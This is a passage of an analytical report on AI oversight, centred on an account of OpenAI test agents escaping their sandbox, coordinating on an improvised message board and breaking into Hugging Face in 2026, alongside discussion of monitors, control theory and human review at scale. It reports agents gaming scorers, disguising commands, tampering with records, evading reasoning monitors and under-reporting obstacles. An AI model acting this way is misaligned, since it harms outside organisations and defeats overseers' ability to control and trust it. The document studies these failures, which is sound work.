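Both the current time horizon and its rate of growth are uncertain. METR's January figures had the horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019, and several later estimates are close to four months. Starting from 16 hours, a year of growth would bring the horizon to about 275 hours at the first rate, 58 at the second and 128 at the third. In 40-hour weeks, that range runs from a week and a half to seven weeks of work. The starting figure is uncertain because METR found a fault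 in its method in March 2026, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

Mistakes in a test can put the highest possible score below 100 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a perfect programmer could lose up to 16 per cent of the marks. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

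Test results also depend on the software that turns a model into an agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 per cent on this benchmark with Pimpale and colleagues' simple software and 62.2 per cent with the best public software. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with software that included features OpenAI designed for managing its memory. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the lower figure to compare models fairly. A regulator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve needs the higher one, and even that may prove too low if somebody writes better software after the test.

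### What each position can claim

People who think such systems can't be governed can claim that no existing method covers abilities nobody has thought to test, and that nobody can reliably predict when a particular dangerous skill will appear, but not that abilities usually arrive without warning. The arithmetic of ten steps partly supports both sides in Yudkowsky and Soares's dispute with Paul Christiano. A developer who measures single steps may see a dangerous ability approaching through several generations of models, as Christiano expects, while someone who waits for the first complete attack may get very little notice.

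Perrow's followers can point out that nearly all these forecasts concern one model taking one test. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents exchanging messages, and no forecast of a single model's score would have shown how they would work together. Betley and colleagues also found that training a model on flawed code made it hostile, which is the kind of hidden connection Perrow had in mind, although it caused no accident.

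The evidence for relying on disciplined organisations is strongest for abilities that developers already measure. A careful company can test a model on each step of a task as well as the whole, use the best available agent software, write harder tests before models master the old ones, and add safeguards well before they are forecast to be necessary. These measures take money and time, and they would catch an odd change in behaviour only if the company also tested the model on subjects unrelated to its training.

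Those who compare AI with markets can say that Epoch's index behaves somewhat like economic growth, which is easier to predict than how a single firm will do. Danzig's proposal to treat a model as a junior official on probation requires time to observe the model rather than a forecast. That time may be short, since the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to more than half in under six months.

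Advocates of resilience can use the general trend without knowing which ability will come next. The trend is good reason for a hospital or a school to expect more capable attackers every year and to start replacing old computers now. But they can't work out from it whether they have one year or three to finish, and planning for one year is more cautious but costs more.

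## Whether developers heed warnings and keep their own limits

A warning about a dangerous ability is useful only if the people who receive it act on it, and they often work for the company that built the model. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in is an unusually well-documented case of a frontier developer being surprised by its own system, because OpenAI has since published a detailed account and outside investigators have examined part of it. In the same year, developers also paused training, withheld a model and rewrote their promises.

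### The warnings before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, without some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the trouble began earlier, in training runs that spring. In May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in an internal service that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board, although OpenAI meant them to work alone.

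OpenAI's staff found out in stages.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not explained how the team followed this up |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network | The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop |
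| 5 July | The shared service had failed under the agents' activity, and responders found signs of administrator-level tampering | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported a flaw to the software's developer; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert led responders to unexpected activity by agents in an ExploitGym test | They began stopping the tests |
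| 20 July | Stolen credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

On 27 June, people investigated the alert, found the correct explanation and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the warnings as ones that the company missed or failed to act on, but the company did not miss this one. The people who investigated it knew about the message board. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the failure eight days later did not know about it. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect, so the clearest sign that the agents were cooperating disappeared before those leaders had understood it.

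In July the responders treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. They closed the routes they knew about, but the models still had the habits they learned in training, and the test still contained tasks the models could not solve. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

Stopping the June test alone would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out came from tests that OpenAI started on or after 7 July.

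### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

Agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, also took part. Fortune (2026) cites a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent had simulated all the destructive commands it sent to the company's cloud, without executing any.

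Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but its staff needed Hugging Face's records to confirm the connection with the break-in. For a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

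During that week the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems. By 19 July they had administrator access to part of its cloud and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders.

OpenAI revised its description of the incident as it learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that OpenAI added the use of four accounts on outside services to its description and said that Astra, its next flagship model, was not involved. The technical report later disclosed that a different model from Astra's family had regained administrator access inside OpenAI on 19 July. This disclosure was less reassuring than the earlier statement about Astra, though it did not necessarily contradict it.

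### What the August reports add

Fortune reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI had promised a report overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI published the technical report on 26 August, together with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but changed this to "should have" in the shorter account, which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

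OpenAI says that the monitoring software it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It reads the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI already had such monitors before July and used them on much of its other work, but not on these tests. The claim is plausible but generous to the company, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors after learning about this kind of behaviour.

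It also matters less than it might seem, because the staff on call had an alert two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI's new rule, which makes a pause the default for the most severe alerts, addresses their decision more directly. On 27 June the responders established that the alert was real. If the rule had existed then and the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to stop the test.

The best evidence on the scale of the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

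The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that they had a way to produce the answer to any ExploitGym task within four hours, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. While active, one agent gave out about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

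In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent disguised what it was doing. This was all on a small scale, and OpenAI found no case of an agent changing the logs that its monitors read. But overseers rely on such records, and the agents were learning to falsify them.

METR openly described the investigation's limits. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the transcripts and could remove anything not already public. The investigators spent six days on its premises and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about wording and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Most importantly, the investigators studied the agents,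 not the staff, and their remit excluded OpenAI's handling of the May sighting and the company's own investigation.

### Incidents at other developers

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, about three months after the earliest ones.

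METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's case was therefore not unique, but the count doesn't show how common such incidents are. Nobody has published how many tests the companies ran, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

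Developers share some of their testers. Irregular, a security company, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Dubach notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the AI Security Institute and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. If a shared contractor sets up a test badly, several developers may suffer the same failure at once. The contractor can also share what it learns at one company with another, if its contracts allow it.

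### Pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI reacted much more strongly once the harm was public. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the research model. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reward-based training of the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

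About three weeks later a research model got onto the internet again, this time through a configuration error. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, so it began on 20 September, the day of the escape. OpenAI acted much faster than it had in the spring, when nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop the tests.

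During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. They succeeded, and staff fixed the weaknesses the agents had used and restricted internet access. OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This offers only modest assurance, because the route agents took in July wasn't trivial.

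METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses on 22 October, from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

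The clearest case of a developer showing restraint against its commercial interests is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said only that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. The company gave up a new flagship model while competing closely with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares to the public.

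OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. OpenAI had made some changes to its own disadvantage. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes stricter limits on security work, which also made the model less useful for permitted tasks, and a central system called Control Room that monitors models' work inside the company and can stop it.

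But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, to omit obstacles from its reports on its work, a problem similar to one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. OpenAI released the model while still investigating the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI had made those monitors one of its main safeguards after July.

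### What OpenAI's own limits required

OpenAI could have run the tests in July while fully complying with its Preparedness Framework. The research model was not intended for release, and the framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its "Critical" threshold. OpenAI did not place any model at that threshold until 1 September.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The framework then calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in the Critical category on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

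OpenAI can reply that it had slowed the model's development in early August to strengthen its safeguards, so the limit did affect its conduct. But OpenAI judges its own compliance. By mid-November it had released at least four models at the Critical level. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026), an article on a small French site, reports that one of them came out four days after OpenAI announced the September pause. The threshold has required OpenAI to add safeguards but has hardly limited what it will build or sell.

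### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped this promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may soon belong to someone less careful. But companies in a close race seldom have a significant lead, so the exception could cover most cases where a promise to pause would matter. One revision isn't enough to establish a pattern, but by the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, Anthropic's looks like a response to competition, because the new condition depends on rivals' progress and not on how dangerous the model is.

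Anthropic nevertheless paused some work in the summer, after its models had harmed other organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The company had earlier dropped its promise of a general pause. Written pledges therefore seem to be a poor guide to what a developer will do, since it may do either less or more than it promised.

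### The reported end of OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies this, and the report remains unconfirmed. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected and apologised for an earlier version of the story. Engadget understands that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report as of 18 August, when The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added OpenAI's denial.

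At OpenAI, separate research leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and all of them report to the head of safety. According to The Next Web, the case for this arrangement is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may see problems sooner. The case against it is that no single team sees all the risks together, and that the people who must object to a release work alongside those who want it.

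The events of May to July support both sides. Different people at OpenAI knew about the message board, the escapes and the failed service, but nobody connected them in time. But on either account, the Preparedness team still existed during those months and didn't prevent the attack.

OpenAI's history gives critics some reason for suspicion. It had already dissolved its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February that it had moved that team's seven employees elsewhere. OpenAI announced the September pause itself, and The Next Web suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI also announced the next one or somebody else discovered it.

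### Four explanations of the attack

The Foundation for American Innovation called the attack a normal accident, in Perrow's sense. The evidence for interactive complexity is good. OpenAI had reasons to give agents a shared service, train models to persist, reward cooperation and test them on very hard tasks, and the attack came from the combination. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

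The evidence for tight coupling is weaker. Once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds joined within hours, but OpenAI's staff had already had weeks to act. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes and misunderstood what their instruments showed, whereas the responders on 27 June understood a good deal. OpenAI has not published the responders' notes, which might show whether they could have recognised the wider danger from the information they had.

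Those notes would also help test an explanation based on Vaughan's normalization of deviance. OpenAI was already familiar with models cheating and says it had patched the vast majority of the cases it had observed. Someone who has seen many harmless cheats may well see another as routine. The two employees had earlier warned executives about poor monitoring, but this had not slowed the tests.

But NASA's engineers kept accepting the same damage for more than four years. At OpenAI the sequence took about two months, and different people saw different parts of it. The OpenAI case looks more like what Vaughan called structural secrecy. To establish normalization, investigators would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had already dismissed. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it detected and responded to the early signs.

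A simpler explanation is bad management. After any accident, critics can name a precaution that would have prevented it, so this explanation is convincing only if the precaution was known and practical beforehand, as monitoring was here. OpenAI had to switch off the safeguards that block hacking to measure the model's hacking ability, but it could have kept the monitors, which can watch a model without changing what it can do. After the attack, it also promised to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this had been unclear.

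The defence is that the agents used previously unknown software flaws, and that OpenAI knows of no earlier case in which a group of agents had attacked anyone without permission. This excuses the weak sandbox more than the decisions to continue testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates it by saying that OpenAI knew in late May that models were reaching the internet. A team at OpenAI knew, but it remains unpublished whether that team told anyone with the authority to stop the work, which would make a large difference to who was at fault.

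OpenAI concluded that the models' training had failed as much as its security had, according to CyberScoop. It searched old training records and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for unintended ways to finish a task, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score. Serious cases of agents secretly sharing data also became more common during training. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

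Training can't be the whole explanation, since the models behaved very differently in other conditions. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that its customers' models use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't tell how much the instructions encouraged them. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and examine their training data.

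The September escape is a small test of the last two explanations. By then OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes, extended its monitoring and begun training models to stop when a task is impossible. A model still escaped, which suggests that neither the training nor the sandboxes were good enough yet, although that model may have learned this behavior before the changes. Staff stopped the run the same day, which they could also have done in June, even with the model and software flaws they had then.

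## Whether overseers can match what they oversee

Staff can stop a runaway test on the day it goes wrong only if somebody notices what a few of its thousands of agents are doing and has a response that works. W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of how animals, machines and organisations regulate themselves. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he worked out that any regulator, and so any overseer, needs at least enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. He called this the law of requisite variety.

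### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

Ashby treated regulation as a game. A disturbance comes first, the regulator sees it and chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome. This example has six disturbances and three responses, and the letters stand for outcomes.

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | e |
| 2 | b | d | f |
| 3 | e | a | c |
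| 4 | f | b | d |
| 5 | c | e | a |
| 6 | d | f | b |

A regulator who wants outcome *a* can get it after disturbances 1, 3 and 5 by choosing responses A, B and C respectively. No response produces *a* after disturbances 2, 4 and 6, but she can get *b* each time. She can therefore limit the outcomes of the six disturbances to two, but not to one.

The limit arises because no letter appears twice in the same column. If she uses one response against two disturbances, she gets two different outcomes. With 100 kinds of disturbance and 10 responses, she has to use at least one response against 10 or more disturbances, and those alone produce 10 different outcomes. In general,

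number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

An overseer would need 100 responses to hold 100 disturbances to a single outcome. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's summary of his law of requisite variety, "only variety can destroy variety", where variety means the number of different possibilities. His 1958 paper *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* connects the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon showed that a channel for correcting errors can remove no more error than the amount of information it carries.

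The calculation assumes that the regulator identifies every disturbance correctly and in time to respond. Overseers of AI often can't do this, so they may do worse than the minimum. The calculation also assumes that the same response to different disturbances never produces the same outcome. Where that is false, overseers may do much better.

### More responses or fewer possibilities

An overseer with too few responses can acquire more or reduce what the system can do. Suppose a company's agents can cause 100 kinds of trouble and its staff have 10 ways to respond. The company could hire specialists and install software until it had 100 responses. It could also take away the agents' internet access and other permissions until only 10 kinds of trouble remained.

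The British management consultant Stafford Beer applied both remedies to organisations. He reasoned that managers can never have as many responses as their company has problems, so most problems have to be solved where they arise. In 1971 Chile's socialist government hired him to help run the industries it had nationalised. Factories sent figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer was to compare each one with its normal range and ignore ordinary variation. If a figure was unusual, the system would alert the factory first, and more senior managers only if the factory had not solved the problem within a set time. The filter left senior managers with fewer problems, and the factories supplied responses that the managers lacked.

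The telex network helped the government keep supplies moving during a truck owners' strike in October 1972. But much of the system was unfinished when a military coup ended the project in 1973, so Chile's experience provides little evidence of how well Beer's method works. Such a filter also detects only unusual values in the figures that someone chose to collect.

In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), Herbert Simon considered how to divide a system into parts by imagining two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. The first has to assemble a whole watch without stopping, because it falls to pieces if he is interrupted. The second builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units, so he loses only the unit he is working on when he is interrupted. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption as each part is added, the first watchmaker completes about one attempt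 in 23,000, while the second completes nine units out of ten.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within units but only weakly between them. A manager can then leave each unit to its own supervisor and watch the connections between units. If 1,200 agents can all exchange messages, they form 719,400 pairs. If a company divides them into 12 teams, with one channel between each pair of teams, the manager has 66 channels to watch. This works only if the agents can't open other channels, as OpenAI's agents did through a shared software store before the attack on Hugging Face.

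### When a few responses are enough

A household fuse has one response, cutting off the current, which is enough for any fault that draws too much current because the householder doesn't care which appliance caused it. Overseers may also care about only a few outcomes. If each of 10 responses produced the same acceptable outcome for a different set of 10 disturbances, those 10 responses would be enough for all 100 disturbances.

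An overseer can suspend an agent without understanding its plans. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all 11 agents that AI analysts working for METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, though it did not confirm this. But suspension can't recall a password that an agent has already sent out, and it interrupts useful work.

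An overseer's responses are also hard to count. "Pause the agent" could count as one response or as 30,000, one for each agent. In *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, Berrisford (2019) calls applications of the law to institutions "more art than science". Nobody can count a model's possible actions, divide by the number of a regulator's responses, and show that the regulator must fail.

Ashby and Roger Conant published a related theorem in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Nobody has a good model of how a large neural network works, but the theorem is less ominous for AI than its title suggests. It concerns the simplest of the best possible regulators, and "model" means only that the regulator's responses correspond to the system's states. A thermostat that turns the heating on when a room is cold meets that condition without representing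 the room in any detail.

### How much people can still review

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show that people can now check little of an AI company's work one item at a time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. Spending ten seconds checking each one would take about 17,000 full-time reviewers.

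Software does nearly all the checking. One monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about 1 in 47,000, or some 21,000 over the month. Another examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reach a person. The design fits Beer's ideas, but it works only if those 50 are the ones that most need human review. The small number of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Staff could learn more by also reading a random sample of what the monitors let through.

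Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The company cautioned that this is an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power.

There is better evidence on how human review changes when output grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed software changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, they compared each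 developer's output before and after starting to use it, and adjusted for company-wide trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Using their more cautious method, the researchers estimate that AI raised each developer's output by about 46 per cent, although they are more confident that it raised output than of how much. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

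| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. If these figures have comparable starting points, the company's staff reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the added human review was also thin. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without a comment roughly doubled.

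The software did not obviously get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but note that these measures miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. A company that can quickly reverse a bad change may reasonably accept less review, because reversing it deals with many kinds of mistake. That reasoning doesn't apply when a change does harm that can't be undone, such as exposing customers' data.

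This was one company, with unlimited access to AI tools and strong pressure to use them, and other organisations have kept up better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjustment for who contributed them. Among the contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 per cent. Human review therefore seems to weaken most where AI does the largest share of the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has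 become the bottleneck at Anthropic too.

### AI systems that check other AI systems

Automated review gives overseers the speed they lack, but when harmful decisions are rare, even an accurate monitor is hard to use because most of its alarms are false. Suppose one in a million decisions by AI agents is harmful, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful decisions but wrongly flags one harmless decision in 10,000. Out of a billion decisions, it would catch 990 harmful ones, miss 10 and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. A second AI could sort the alarms, but people would then see only those it classed as serious, and it might share the monitor's blind spots.

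Developers can reduce that risk by using an older, weaker model as the monitor, since people have more reason to trust it, and having people review only the actions it flags as most suspicious. Redwood Research has tested this approach. But the weaker model may be unable to interpret what the stronger one is doing, which brings back the mismatch Ashby described. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning will also become less useful as that reasoning gets harder to follow.

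The investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested AI oversight in practice. The three investigators from METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading.

The AI analysts were good at some narrow tasks. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and identified a likely author for six more. They also helped build a method for estimating when each action took place. Its typical error was about 12 seconds, although it was less reliable where a transcript contained few recorded times. But in an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, an AI analyst identified who wrote only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later identified who wrote 6, so the analyst had missed at least half of those it could have found.

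They were worse at judging what mattered. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed that agents were disguising their commands, and a later search for tampering led to the discovery of at least 96 successful cases.

The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change, though their approval did not excuse it.

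About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model as the analysts. METR noticed no case of an analyst lying, but was not confident that it would have detected one.

These examples don't establish an error rate, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated code reviewers, too. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. But it also says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, so researchers could have read hardly any of the records.

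Even then, human attention ran short. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not always highlight the main findings. The analysts searched the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, but the investigators had too little time to make much use of the final results for three of them, including attempts to evade security monitoring. AI can help overseers search far more material, but someone still has to decide which findings to believe and what to do about them.

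### Whether control can make matters worse

Some researchers doubt that stronger control is always the right aim. In the opinion article *Is AI becoming feral?*, the Oxford scholars Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez use "feral" for something that was tame, escaped control and became worse than wild, like imported goats that strip an island of its plants. They argue that trying to control a feral system can make it more dangerous. A developer might treat each strange event as a familiar fault, add another test and feel safer, while missing how agents, markets and institutions affect one another. A hurried repair might also push the behaviour somewhere less visible.

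The idea is older than the current concern about AI agents. *Getting Your Head Around Post-Normal Science* describes a 2011 paper in which Ravetz and Ramírez argued that conventional thinking about risk can make environmental disasters worse. American forestry is an example. For decades the US Forest Service tried to put out every fire as quickly as possible, which in many forests let dead wood and undergrowth build up and feed larger fires. Foresters now reduce the danger partly by lighting small fires on purpose, but this is also a form of control.

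Printing is the article's main historical example. Religious reformers used the press in ways its early users had not foreseen and could not contain, until King James I had an English Bible produced under royal and church supervision. The king's translators drew heavily on the work of William Tyndale, whose English New Testament the authorities had burned some 85 years earlier. The case supports the claim that suppression can fail, but it also shows that an institution can regain some control by accepting part of what it had tried to stop. Ravetz and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that a feral system need not end in catastrophe.

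The attack on Hugging Face gives their argument some support, since the agents' mistaken belief that a scorer would inspect their records encouraged more dangerous behaviour. Removing all inspection would have been little better, because agents could have cheated freely and OpenAI would have trusted their scores.

Other controls had no such effect. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and locked out the remaining agents, some took it for a technical fault and waited. The instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers' models also made attacks on infrastructure much rarer. Ravetz and colleagues are right that control *can* make matters worse, but they don't say when it will. This limited evidence suggests that controls that give a system a reason to hide its behaviour are riskier than those that take away its means of doing harm.

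Their practical advice is less radical than their metaphor. They want institutions to take weak signals seriously, invite critics, rehearse for events that standard risk models leave out, and choose measures that people can monitor and reverse. OpenAI could have made its July rebuild of the shared software store reversible by keeping a copy of the agents' first message board, which the rebuild erased. Its staff would then have had a chance to read the messages before restarting the tests.

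## Whether outside oversight can be informed, timely and independent

OpenAI's staff could have kept a copy of the agents' message board, but nobody outside the company could make them read it. Regulators, inspectors and auditors are supposed to apply that pressure. To do it well, they have to know enough, learn it soon enough, and not depend on the company they are judging.

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to be both early and well informed, a problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, jobs, buildings and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they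 raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars would do to cities, they had already built the suburbs.

Because nobody can foresee the harm, Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily. For example, a hospital that adopts an AI system but keeps enough staff who can work without it can still drop the system in the third year of use. Correcting a mistake requires somebody to find it and somebody with the power to act, and older industries have assigned these roles in very different ways.

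### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees check parts on its behalf. In the years of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

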